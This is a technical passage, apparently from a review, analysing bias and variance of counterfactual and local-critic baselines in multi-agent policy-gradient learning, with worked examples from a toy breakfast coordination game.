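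The baseline may also depend on the policy. Foerster and colleagues write that its "expectation does not", which is loosely worded, because the average of the counterfactual baseline is the value of the history, which changes with the policy. The average of the baseline times the score is what stays at zero. The policy-gradient formula differentiates only the log-probability and uses the baseline as a number computed from the current policy, so a program that differentiates automatically has to treat the baseline as a constant. If it differentiates the baseline too, the product rule adds the term $-\log \pi_i \nabla b$. In the Morning Game this term averages 0.17, so agent 1 gets a gradient of 0.42 instead of 0.25.

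### The general condition

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a more general result. Let $B_i$ be any random quantity with a finite mean square, $H$ the history and $A_i$ the agent's own action. Subtracting $B_i$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}[B_i \mid H, A_i] = \mathbb{E}[B_i \mid H].$$

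The condition is that, given the history, the baseline's expected value is the same whichever action the agent took. The proof replaces $B_i$ with its expected value given the history and the action. Under this condition, that value depends only on the history, so it factors out of the average over actions, leaving the average score, which is zero.

The condition restricts only the expected value. A baseline that is always 1.5 after pickles, and either 0.5 or 2.5 with equal chance after cereal, satisfies it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) has a less artificial example for a single agent. Its baseline is the return $Z$ multiplied by

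$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{P(a \mid h, Z)},$$

where the denominator is the probability that the agent took action $a$, judged in hindsight from the return. This baseline depends on both the action and the return, but it adds no bias. By Bayes' rule the ratio equals $P(Z \mid h) / P(Z \mid h, a)$, so the average over the returns that follow action $a$ is $\sum_Z P(Z \mid h)\, Z$. That is the value of the history, and it is the same for every action.

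The argument requires every return to be possible after every action, but in the Morning Game a return of 3 is impossible after pickles. The hindsight baseline averages 0.75 after cereal and 0.25 after pickles, and agent 1's update averages 0.125, half the true gradient. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a similar requirement in its theorem on hindsight information. The information must not rule out any action the policy might have taken, which excludes using the action itself, for example. If the information is independent of the action given the history, no correction is needed.

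In a team, whether a baseline leaves an agent's expected gradient unchanged depends largely on whether it uses information from after the agent's action. When an agent draws its action with its own random numbers, the action gives no further information about the state, the teammates' histories or their simultaneous actions. A baseline may therefore use any of these, and it may hold all, some or none of the teammates' actions fixed. In the Morning Game, the counterfactual baseline and the plain average payoff both leave agent 1's gradient at 0.25. Later states and rewards may depend on the action, so a baseline that uses them may change the expected gradient. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* sets a stricter rule for teams of language models: the baseline must be independent of the agent's sampled actions.

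A critic's weights can also carry information about the action. Suppose a critic stores one value per breakfast, starting at zero, and replaces it with each payoff it trains on. If the program trains this critic on a single breakfast and then uses it to compute the baseline for that breakfast, agent 1's baseline with milk is 1.5 after cereal but 0 after pickles. The return minus this baseline, times the score, averages 0.125. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore require a critic that is either fixed or "cross-fitted", meaning that it supplies baselines only for episodes it has not trained on. Strictly speaking, COMA breaks this rule because it trains the critic on a batch before computing that batch's advantages. The effect is probably small when one action barely changes the weights of a large network.

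The guarantee that errors leave the expected gradient unchanged covers only the baseline. COMA subtracts its baseline from the critic's estimate of the joint action's value, not from the return, and errors in that estimate can bias the gradient.

### Baselines that depend on the agent's own action

The clearest violation is a baseline that depends on the agent's own action. Let agent 1's baseline be the average payoff of the food it chose, which is 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. The baseline times the score then averages $0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Subtracting it leaves agent 1 with an expected gradient of zero. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, identify the step of the proof that fails. A baseline $b(h, a)$ varies with the action, so it cannot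 be factored out of the sum over actions.

One remedy is to add back what the subtraction removes:

$$\big(G - b(h, a)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) \;+\; \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h)\, b(h, a')\, \nabla \log \pi(a' \mid h).$$

The second term depends only on the policy and the baseline, so the program can compute it without more experience. In the example, the first term averages 0 and the second is 0.25. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback*, prove that the sum of the two terms is unbiased no matter which fitted critic supplies $b$.

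Thomas and Brunskill propose a different remedy, a "compatible" critic whose output is a weighted sum of the components of the score, $f_w(h, a) = w^\top \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$. They train it by least squares to predict the action value minus the baseline, and multiply the score by $f_w + b$. At the least-squares optimum, the product of the critic's remaining error and the score averages to zero, so the error does not bias the gradient.

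Some violations are harmless. Several methods for training language models sample a group of $G$ responses and use the group's mean reward as the baseline, although that mean includes the reward of the response being evaluated. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. With groups of four breakfasts, agent 1's average update would be 0.1875 instead of 0.25. A higher learning rate would make up for the difference.

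### The dispute over action-dependent baselines

Around 2017, several groups working on single agents used the correction term to build baselines that depend on both the state and the action. They reported much less noise and faster learning, supposedly without bias. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured the noise on simulated walking robots and found that learned baselines of this kind reduced it no more than baselines that depend on the state alone. They also found that the code behind the earlier results differed from the published methods.

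The code for Q-Prop, one of these methods, rescaled the term containing the baseline to unit variance but not the correction term. The two terms no longer had matching weights, so the gradient was biased. Tucker and colleagues compared the original code with an unbiased version that rescaled both terms and with TRPO, a standard method that uses an ordinary baseline. They ran each with ten random seeds. On two simulated robots, the unbiased version did about as well as TRPO, and the biased version beat both. On a simple pole-balancing task, there was almost no difference.

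Another group had reported that an action-dependent baseline reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude. But their value function, which should already have removed most of the noise, fitted poorly. Tucker and colleagues added a baseline that depended only on the state and got a comparable reduction. That group's code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before computing the gradient from it, the same mistake as in the example of the critic that copies payoffs. A flexible enough network could fit the batch perfectly, leaving no learning signal. In practice the biased version did best on one robot and was unstable on the other.

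So some of the reported gains were real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for less noise. Kuba and colleagues cite Tucker and colleagues for the claim that action-dependent baselines have no advantage, whereas *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) says more cautiously that simple baselines can match or outperform them when the value function is accurate. Tucker and colleagues themselves limited their conclusion to common continuous-control tasks. They expected action-dependent baselines to help more where one action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff.

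The dispute is weaker evidence about counterfactual baselines than it may appear. Like COMA's baselines for teammates, the baselines that Wu and colleagues use for a robot's joints need no correction term as long as the joints' actions are independent given the state. Tucker and colleagues could not check the code for this method because it was not yet available.

More recently, Zhao and colleagues showed that the exact action value may not be the baseline with the least variance when several decisions share parameters, although Tucker and colleagues had taken it to be. In their example, a policy makes two binary choices with the same parameter and earns a reward of 1 only if both choices are 1. Using the exact action values as baselines leaves a variance of 3/64, while a different unbiased baseline reduces it to zero.

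### Teammates who see the action first

The proof assumes that the teammates' actions are independent of the agent's own action. This assumption fails when a teammate sees the action before choosing. In a version of the Morning Game, agent 1 chooses the food first, and agent 2 always matches it, with milk for cereal and vodka for pickles. If $p$ is the probability of cereal, the expected payoff is $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. The derivative of this payoff with respect to $p$ is 2, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to agent 1's parameter is 0.25, so the true gradient is 0.5.

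COMA's baseline, which holds the drink fixed, is still 1.5 with milk and 0.5 with vodka:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2's reply | Payoff | Baseline, reply fixed | Advantage × score | Baseline, reply averaged | Advantage × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | milk | 3 | 1.5 | +0.75 | 2 | +0.5 |
| pickles | vodka | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.25** | | **0.5** |

With the reply fixed, the average is 0.25, half the true gradient. The baseline compares cereal and milk with pickles and milk, although this agent 2 would never serve milk with pickles. The baseline depends on agent 1's action, even though that action is not one of its inputs, because the food can be inferred from the drink.

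The error can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose agent 2 answers cereal with vodka every time, and pickles with vodka 40% of the time. Cereal then always earns 0 and pickles earn 0.4 on average, so the true gradient is −0.1. The baseline with a fixed reply gives +0.05, so agent 1 learns to choose cereal, the worse food, more often.

Deshmukh and colleagues correct this by holding only the earlier actions fixed. Their baseline is the expected reward given what the agent saw before it acted, averaged over its own possible actions and its teammates' replies to each. Agent 1 has seen nothing, so its baseline is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$, and both breakfasts give an update of 0.5. They prove that, among baselines that depend only on the earlier actions, this one minimises the expected square of the agent's signal once the signal has been averaged over later replies. Agent 2 can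 still hold agent 1's food fixed, because it sees that choice before acting.

Agents therefore have to choose independently only within each step of play, not across steps. Ben-Gal and Tong arrange agents in layers for this reason. Agents in the same layer do not see one another's output, so they can use one another's actions in their baselines. A planner followed by a solver forms two layers, and the planner's baseline must not hold the solver's answer fixed. In a Dec-POMDP with simultaneous moves, teammates can react only at later steps, and the critic's value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ already averages over those reactions.

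### Shared randomness

Agents that do not see one another can still make correlated choices if they use the same random numbers. This can happen by accident when two simulated agents' random-number generators start from the same seed. For example, both agents might receive the same number $u$ between 0 and 1. Agent 1 picks cereal when $u$ is below 0.5, and agent 2 picks milk when $u$ is below 0.6. They mismatch only when $u$ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

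If agent 1 raises its threshold slightly, some breakfasts of pickles and milk, which earn 0, become cereal and milk, which earn 3. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the threshold is therefore 3, and the true gradient is 0.75. But the reward times agent 1's usual score averages 0.55, and subtracting the counterfactual baseline lowers that to 0.35. The estimate without a baseline is wrong because the probability of a breakfast is no longer the product of two separate probabilities, so the joint gradient does not split into a separate term for each agent. The baseline adds a second error because the drink again carries information about the food.

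Using separate random seeds removes accidental correlation between agents' actions. If agents coordinate deliberately through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, they can include the signal in their histories. They then choose independently given the signal, and the proof applies as long as the scores and the baseline use probabilities conditioned on it. If the policy itself correlates the actions, as in a robot whose joints share random variation, one can treat the actions as sequential and hold only the earlier ones fixed. Wu and colleagues treat policies with correlated actions separately from their main method.

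### Data from an older policy

The scores average to zero only when the actions come from the policy used to compute the scores. Suppose agent 1 collected its data while picking cereal half the time, but now picks it 80% of the time. Under the new policy, cereal has a score of 0.2 and pickles −0.8. The two foods are equally common in the old data, so the average score is −0.3, and subtracting a baseline $b$ shifts the average update by $0.3b$. A baseline of 1 adds 0.3, while the true gradient under the new policy is only 0.16.

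The usual correction is to weight each sample by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here the ratios are 1.6 for cereal and 0.4 for pickles, and the weighted scores average $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0$, so subtracting the baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Programs often limit the ratios because a few large ones can dominate a batch. Han and Hu show that limiting them breaks the cancellation. If the ratios are limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, the weighted scores average −0.2 and a baseline of 1 shifts the expected update by 0.2. They analyse a remedy called score centering, which they credit to Marek and Ryabinin. It subtracts this average from the weighted scores, which become +0.44 and −0.44. The expected update is then 0.22 whatever the baseline. It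 still differs from the true value of 0.16 because the limited ratios do not fully correct for the old data.

Only agent $i$'s own ratio matters for its baseline, because the proof holds the teammates' actions fixed. The value of an action is harder to correct because it depends on what the teammates do now. When agents update one after another on the same batch, the correction multiplies the ratios of all the agents already updated. Deshmukh and colleagues note that the variance of this correction can grow exponentially with the number of those agents. They avoid the product by updating agents in the order they act. When an agent's turn to update comes, it and the agents after it still follow the policies that produced the data, so its advantage given the earlier actions needs no correction. However, those earlier actions still occur in the batch as often as they did under the old policies.

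COMA discards its data after every round, which avoids most of this problem, but its exploration could still cause it on a smaller scale. If the network gives cereal a probability of 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the agent picks cereal 70% of the time, and the network's scores average −0.2 instead of 0. Foerster and colleagues define the policy as the mixture of the network's output and the uniform distribution, so the scores should come from the mixture.

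### COMA's convergence lemma

Foerster and colleagues use the zero-bias result to prove a lemma about convergence. Once the baseline drops out, the sum of the agents' gradients is the gradient of a single controller whose policy happens to be a product. A theorem by Konda and Tsitsiklis from 2000 already covers such a controller. The lemma concludes that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{k \to \infty} \lVert \nabla J(\theta_k) \rVert = 0,$$

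where $k$ counts the updates. It assumes the following, among other conditions:

- the policy is differentiable;
- the critic is compatible with the policy, as in Thomas and Brunskill's construction;
- the critic learns by TD(1), so its targets are full returns and do not contain its own estimates;
- both learning rates are small enough, and the actor learns sufficiently slowly compared with the critic.

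The actor updates slowly so that the critic has time to learn the current policy's values before the policy changes. Compatibility ensures that the critic's remaining error does not affect the gradient, but it restricts what the critic can represent. The logarithm of the joint policy is a sum over agents, so a critic built only from its score is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. In the Morning Game, the best such critic gives cereal an advantage of +0.5 whatever agent 2 pours. Agent 1's gradient is exactly right, but the critic cannot represent that cereal is good with milk and bad with vodka.

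For StarCraft, Foerster and colleagues used a deep network critic trained with TD(0.8), so the lemma does not cover the algorithm they tested.

The conclusion is also weaker than the phrase "locally optimal policy" used to introduce it. It guarantees only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, not that the policy settles down or performs well where the gradient is small. If the Morning Game starts with cereal and milk each at a probability of 0.25, both gradients are zero and the expected payoff is 0.75. That is less than the team would earn from always having pickles and vodka, let alone cereal and milk. It is not even a local optimum, since raising both probabilities together increases the payoff. Nearly deterministic policies also have small gradients. With cereal at 99% and milk at 1%, the team earns about 0.04 per breakfast, yet neither agent's gradient exceeds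 0.03 in size.

The lemma does not cover how long learning takes, which depends on the noise in the gradient estimate. The proof includes a passing remark that the baseline reduces variance, but an unbiased baseline can also increase it. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with one agent and two actions that pay 0 and 1, where the baseline is the exact expected reward. When the agent picks the better action 90% of the time, subtracting the baseline multiplies the gradient estimate's variance by 64.

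## Where the noise in an agent's gradient comes from

The unbiased signals for agent 1 in the Morning Game all average 0.25, but the updates from single breakfasts scatter around that average by very different amounts. The scatter depends on what goes into the number that multiplies the score. A joint critic's value reflects how good the situation is, what the agent did, what its teammates did, and how well those choices fit together. Only the effect of the agent's own choice contributes to its expected gradient, while the other three add noise.

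### Four parts of the joint value

Take a single state that every agent observes, so that only the actions are random. The joint value then splits into four parts:

$$Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = V + \alpha(a_i) + \beta(\mathbf{a}_{-i}) + \iota(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

- $V$ is the overall mean, the average of $Q$ when all agents follow their policies.
- $\alpha(a_i)$ is the separate effect of the agent's own action. It equals the average of $Q$ over the teammates' policies, minus $V$.
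- $\beta(\mathbf{a}_{-i})$ is the separate effect of the teammates' actions. It equals the average of $Q$ over the agent's own policy, minus $V$.
- $\iota(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$ is the interaction, which is whatever the other three leave over.

The analysis of variance uses the same split. Because the agents choose independently, $\alpha$ averages to zero over the agent's policy, and $\beta$ averages to zero over the teammates' policies. The interaction averages to zero over either side's actions when the other side's actions are held fixed.

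With uniform policies in the Morning Game, the mean payoff is 1. Cereal and milk each average 0.5 above the mean, and pickles and vodka each average 0.5 below it. For cereal with milk, the mean plus the two individual effects is $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. The actual payoff is 3, so the interaction is +1.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $V$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\iota$ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | milk | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 3 |
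| cereal | vodka | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| pickles | milk | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| pickles | vodka | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 1 |

Each part's contribution to the expected gradient is the average of that part times agent 1's score. $V$ and $\beta$ contribute zero, like any valid baseline, because they do not depend on agent 1's action. The interaction also contributes zero because it averages to zero over agent 2's drinks, whichever food agent 1 picks. Only $\alpha$ contributes, and its product with the score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for cereal and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ for pickles.

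### What each signal keeps

A state-value baseline removes $V$. The counterfactual baseline averages $Q$ over the agent's own action, which gives $V + \beta$, so it also removes the teammates' separate effect, $\beta$. A local critic averages over the teammates' actions, so its value is $V + \alpha$. Subtracting the local critic's average over the agent's own action leaves only $\alpha$, the local advantage.

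With exact critics and uniform policies, agent 1's updates are:

| Signal | Parts kept | Cereal, milk | Cereal, vodka | Pickles, milk | Pickles, vodka | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value | $V+\alpha+\beta+\iota$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Joint value minus state value | $\alpha+\beta+\iota$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Counterfactual advantage | $\alpha+\iota$ | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
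| Local critic alone | $V+\alpha$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Local advantage | $\alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean contributes 0.25 to the variance, agent 2's separate effect 0.0625 and the interaction 0.25. The counterfactual advantage and the local critic alone happen to have the same variance, although the update from the counterfactual advantage varies only with the drink and that from the local critic only with the food. Adding 10 to every payoff would not change the true gradient or the variance of the counterfactual advantage, but the variance of the local critic alone would rise to 30.25.

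The ranking in the table also depends on the uniform policy. Suppose agent 1 picks cereal 90% of the time. Pickles then have a score of −0.9, so the factor multiplying the score at those rare breakfasts strongly affects the variance. The joint value now has a variance of 0.073 and the counterfactual advantage 0.320, so subtracting the counterfactual baseline more than quadruples the variance. The local advantage, which had no variance under the uniform policy, now has a variance of 0.058, against 0.032 for the local critic alone. Subtracting $V$ or $\beta$ can therefore increase the variance when one action is rare, which is why a different baseline can have the least variance. Averaging over the teammates' actions never increases the variance if the critics are exact. Here it lowers the variance from 0.073 to 0.032 without a baseline, and from 0.320 to 0.058 with one.

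### What the zero leaves out

The zero in the last row of the table depends on the critic already valuing cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. The critic has to learn those values from payoffs of 3 or 0 for cereal and 0 or 1 for pickles, so its estimates are noisy.

Suppose the team has twenty breakfasts, ten with each food, and the local critic's values are the average payoffs of the two foods in this batch. The local advantage then gives the same update at every breakfast, 0.25 times the difference between the two averages. Multiplying each payoff by its score and averaging over the batch gives the same number. This estimate has a variance of 0.0156, so its typical error is half the true gradient. The local critic has not reduced the noise, because it has only done the averaging before the actor's update instead of during it.

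A joint critic has an easier task in this game because each of the four possible breakfasts has a fixed payoff, so it can learn all four values from one example of each. With those values, the counterfactual advantage averaged over the same twenty breakfasts has a variance of 0.0125, slightly less than that of the local advantage with its freshly estimated critic.

Lyu and colleagues described this trade-off between local and joint critics in 2021. An agent that acts on local information has to average over what its teammates might have seen and done. A local critic does this averaging while learning its values, so its training targets are unstable. A joint critic has steadier targets but leaves the averaging to the actor. For a local critic to give a less noisy gradient overall, it must learn from more than the current batch, such as earlier episodes or similar situations elsewhere in the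 task. However, earlier episodes may reflect policies that the teammates no longer follow, which would bias the critic's values.

### Joint critics compared with local critics

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proved the main theorem on this subject, that a joint critic gives a policy gradient with at least as much variance as a local critic does. They assumed that the actors being compared have the same policies and that both critics have converged to the exact values of those policies.

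Write $\mathbf{s}_i$ for agent $i$'s score and $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for the local critic's value. The two estimates are

$$\hat g_{\text{joint}} = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \mathbf{s}_i, \qquad \hat g_{\text{local}} = Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \mathbf{s}_i.$$

An exact local value is the average of the joint value over everything the agent does not know, so the two estimates have the same mean. Their variances can differ only through their mean squares. Once the agent's history and action are fixed, so is its score. What remains is the average of $Q^2$ minus the square of the average of $Q$, which is the variance of $Q$. Therefore

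$$\operatorname{Cov}[\hat g_{\text{joint}}] - \operatorname{Cov}[\hat g_{\text{local}}] = \mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\Big[ \operatorname{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\; \mathbf{s}_i \mathbf{s}_i^\top \Big].$$

The diagonal of the right-hand side contains variances times squared components of the score, and neither can be negative. In the Morning Game, the joint value has a variance of 2.25 after cereal and 0.25 after pickles. Their average is 1.25, and multiplying it by the squared score, 0.25, gives 0.3125, which is the difference between 0.5625 and 0.25 in the table.

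The 2021 proof states the inequality for every entry of the covariance matrix, on the grounds that the outer product of a vector with itself has no negative entries. This is wrong for off-diagonal entries, which are negative when the two score components being multiplied have opposite signs. In the fuller 2024 version, Lyu and colleagues claim the inequality only for the diagonal entries, which is enough for the theorem.

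In 200 trials of the Morning Game, Lyu and colleagues measured the variance of agent 1's updates for each food separately. It was zero with local critics and positive with joint critics. Several earlier papers they cite had suggested that a joint critic reduces variance or stabilises training. This holds for training the critic, because a joint critic can distinguish cereal with milk from cereal with vodka and so sees less variation in its targets. But agent 1 chooses only the food, so a value that also depends on the drink makes its updates noisier.

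The theorem compares critics without baselines, so it does not imply that COMA, which uses a baseline, is noisier than a plain local critic. With 10 added to every payoff, COMA is far less noisy. The same argument also applies when both critics have a baseline, because averaging the counterfactual advantage over what the teammates might have seen and done gives the local advantage. So with exact critics, the local advantage never has more variance than the counterfactual advantage.

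#### Teammates' actions and teammates' observations

In the Morning Game, the extra variance comes entirely from agent 2's choice of drink. Lyu and colleagues call this multi-action variance. When agents see different things, a joint critic's value also varies with what the teammates have observed, and this they call multi-observation variance. The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid h_i, a_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}_{-i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}(Q)\big]}_{\text{multi-action}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\mathbf{h}_{-i}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}[Q]\big)}_{\text{multi-observation}},$$

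where $\mathbf{h}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' histories and every term on the right keeps $h_i$ and $a_i$ fixed.

The Guess Game, which Lyu and colleagues use as an illustration, has both kinds. Each of two agents observes a random bit and then guesses the other's bit. The team gets 10 if both guesses are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Neither agent has any information about the other's bit, so with random guessing a local critic gives every action a value of 0. A joint critic takes both bits and both guesses as input, so its value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 50.

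Each guess contributes +5 or −5 to the total. From agent 1's point of view, whether agent 2's guess is right depends on agent 2's action, which adds 25 of multi-action variance. Whether agent 1's own guess is right depends on the bit agent 2 observed, which adds 25 of multi-observation variance. If agent 2 stopped exploring and always guessed the same bit, the multi-action variance would vanish, but the multi-observation variance would remain.

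The four-part split extends to this game if the teammates' side includes their histories as well as their actions. Agent 2's guess contributes the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so its contribution belongs to $\beta$ and the counterfactual baseline removes it. The contribution of agent 1's guess depends jointly on agent 1's action and agent 2's bit, so it is an interaction and the baseline doesn't remove it. With scores of ±0.5, the variance of agent 1's update is 12.5 for the joint value, 6.25 for the counterfactual advantage and 0 for the local advantage. The true gradient is zero, so every nonzero update that agent 1 gets from a joint critic here is noise.

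In the 2021 version of the game, Lyu and colleagues added a safe action that gives a reward of 5 if both agents choose it. Agents settled on it reliably with local critics but less reliably with a joint critic. Raising the stakes of the guesses from 10 to 100 widened the difference, while larger batches reduced it, as expected if gradient noise was the cause.

Giving the critic the true state adds another source of variance. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a barista serves coffee or tea without knowing which the customer wants, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Given only what the barista knows, the expected value of serving tea is 0. If the critic is also given the customer's preference, that value is either 1 or −1, with a variance of 1. They prove that, for exact critics, a critic with the joint history and the state gives at least as much gradient variance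 as one with the joint history alone, which gives at least as much as a local critic.

### How the noise grows with the team

The comparison so far gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Kuba and colleagues set an upper limit on it, for agents that all see the full state and have exact critics. Let $B_i$ be the largest length that agent $i$'s score can have, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the largest absolute value of agent $j$'s counterfactual advantage, which their paper calls the local advantage. For a joint critic without a baseline,

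$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{joint}}] - \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{local}}] \;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \varepsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\varepsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the $\varepsilon_j$. With the counterfactual baseline, the sum over teammates disappears:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{COMA}}] - \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{local}}] \;\le\; \frac{(\varepsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

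The proof of the first bound starts from the same expression as the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, the squared score times the variance of $Q$ over the teammates' actions. It replaces the squared score with its maximum, $B_i^2$. By a form of the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of a function of several independent choices is at most the sum of the variances that arise when one choice varies at a time. For teammate $j$, this variance is the mean square of its counterfactual advantage, which cannot exceed $\varepsilon_j^2$. The proof of the second bound drops the local critic's variance and bounds COMA's whole variance within a state by $(\varepsilon_i B_i)^2$.

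The last part of both proofs, which sums over time steps, is weaker than the rest because it treats the variance of the total as the sum of the variances at each time step. That is true only if the updates at different time steps are uncorrelated, and in general they are correlated because an action helps determine later states. The bounds are sound for a single time step.

In the Morning Game, $B_1$ is 0.5 and both agents' counterfactual advantages reach 1.5, so with one step both bounds equal 0.5625. The actual excess over the local critic is 0.3125 for the joint value and 0 for the counterfactual advantage.

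Kuba and colleagues conclude that the excess can grow linearly with the number of agents and that the counterfactual baseline lets one "drop the number of agents" from it. That is accurate for the bound, but the variance itself can still grow, because $\varepsilon_i$ may depend on the size of the team. To see how, let $k$ more people join the breakfast, each of whom tosses a coin between two toppings. In one version, a topping adds 1 to the team's payoff or subtracts 1, whatever the food. In the other, one topping adds 1 with cereal and subtracts 1 with pickles, and the other topping does the reverse. Agent 1's true gradient is 0.25 in both versions, but the variances differ:

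| Signal | Toppings with a separate effect | Toppings that interact with the food |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value | $0.5625 + 0.25k$ | $0.5625 + 0.25k$ |
| Counterfactual advantage | $0.25$ | $0.25 + 0.25k$ |
| Local advantage | $0$ | $0$ |

With eight extra people, the variance of the counterfactual advantage is 0.25 in one version and 2.25 in the other. The second bound still holds, because agent 1's largest counterfactual advantage rises from 1.5 to 9.5.

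*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) claims that noise from other agents still grows with team size under counterfactual baselines, and offers this as a reason to guide agents with engineering models instead. The example above helps show that the claim is right about teammates whose actions change what the agent should do, but not about teammates whose effects simply add up. The paper also presents the result of Kuba and colleagues as an approximate equality, with one term for the agent's own exploration and another proportional to the number of teammates. Kuba and colleagues proved an upper bound, which allows for much slower growth.

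*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers teams with a known structure, where values are sums of terms that each involve only some of the agents. An agent can leave out the terms that its action does not affect. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the resulting drop in variance, and the lower bound increases with the variance of the omitted terms. An exact counterfactual baseline would cancel the same terms, since they have the same value for every action the agent could take.

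Measurements on teams of language models fit this pattern. Ben-Gal and Tong compared the shared reward with an estimate of what the team would lose without a given agent. Before training, the estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three agents, 0.15 times in teams of six and 0.09 times in teams of nine. They also compared 40 pairs of unbiased signals in eight small systems where they could compute exact gradients, and agents learned faster with the less noisy signal in 36 of the pairs.

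### Whose noise the counterfactual baseline removes

Two papers seem to contradict each other about COMA. Kuba and colleagues (2021) write that its baseline reduces the noise that other agents cause, and that the large remaining variance comes from the agent's own exploration. In *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021) write that the noise from other agents' exploration remains, and that the baseline "will malfunction" when the teammates, not the agent, cause the variance.

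Kuba and colleagues are right about $\beta$. The counterfactual baseline removes every effect of the teammates that the agent's own choice cannot alter. When the toppings have separate effects, this is all the noise that the extra people add, so the baseline removes all of it. The claim that the baseline malfunctions when other agents cause the variance is therefore too strong.

On $\iota$, Xiao and colleagues correctly point out that the counterfactual advantage is only a sample, which depends on what the teammates happened to do. Cereal has an advantage of +1.5 when agent 2 pours milk and −0.5 when agent 2 pours vodka, but only the average, +0.5, is relevant to an agent that cannot see the drink. They show that replacing the sample with this average leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The average could be computed directly from a joint critic, but the number of combinations of teammates'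 actions grows exponentially with team size. With five agents and ten actions each, there are 10,000 combinations to average over for each action of the agent. They therefore train a local critic instead.

The disagreement about the remaining noise is partly about which agents to attribute it to. Kuba and colleagues expect COMA to be noisy when, for example, a single agent can undo its teammates' errors, and they attribute this noise to the agent's own exploration. But undoing an error is valuable only if a teammate has made one, so the agent's advantage varies with what its teammates did. This noise is therefore largely the interaction that Xiao and colleagues attribute to the teammates.

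A calculation later in the paper by Kuba and colleagues supports this reading. They split the variance in a given state into two terms. The first measures how much the agent's average update changes with its teammates' actions, and the second how much the update varies with the agent's own action while theirs stay fixed. They show that a baseline can change only the second term. In the Morning Game, agent 1's average update is 0.75 with milk and −0.25 with vodka, so the first term is 0.25 for any baseline. The second term is 0.3125 for the joint value and 0 for the counterfactual advantage. All of COMA's remaining noise in this game therefore comes from agent 2's drink.

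The baseline removes noise from teammates even though the term for teammates' actions never changes. This happens because $\beta$ enters the update multiplied by the score, so both agents' choices affect the product. The product's variance of 0.0625 counts as agent 1's own noise if one fixes the drink first, as Kuba and colleagues do, and as noise from agent 2 if one fixes the food first, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues.

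Both ways of counting give the same excess variance for the counterfactual advantage over the local advantage. With exact critics, this excess is $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\, \iota^2\big]$, which is 0.25 in the Morning Game and zero in any task where the agents' effects are additive. In such a task, a local critic could not reduce the noise in COMA's gradient, and training it would still require data.

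## The baseline with the least variance

When agent 1 picks cereal 90% of the time, subtracting the counterfactual baseline more than quadruples the variance of the agent's updates. A baseline can change only the part of the variance that comes from the agent's own choice. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes that part.

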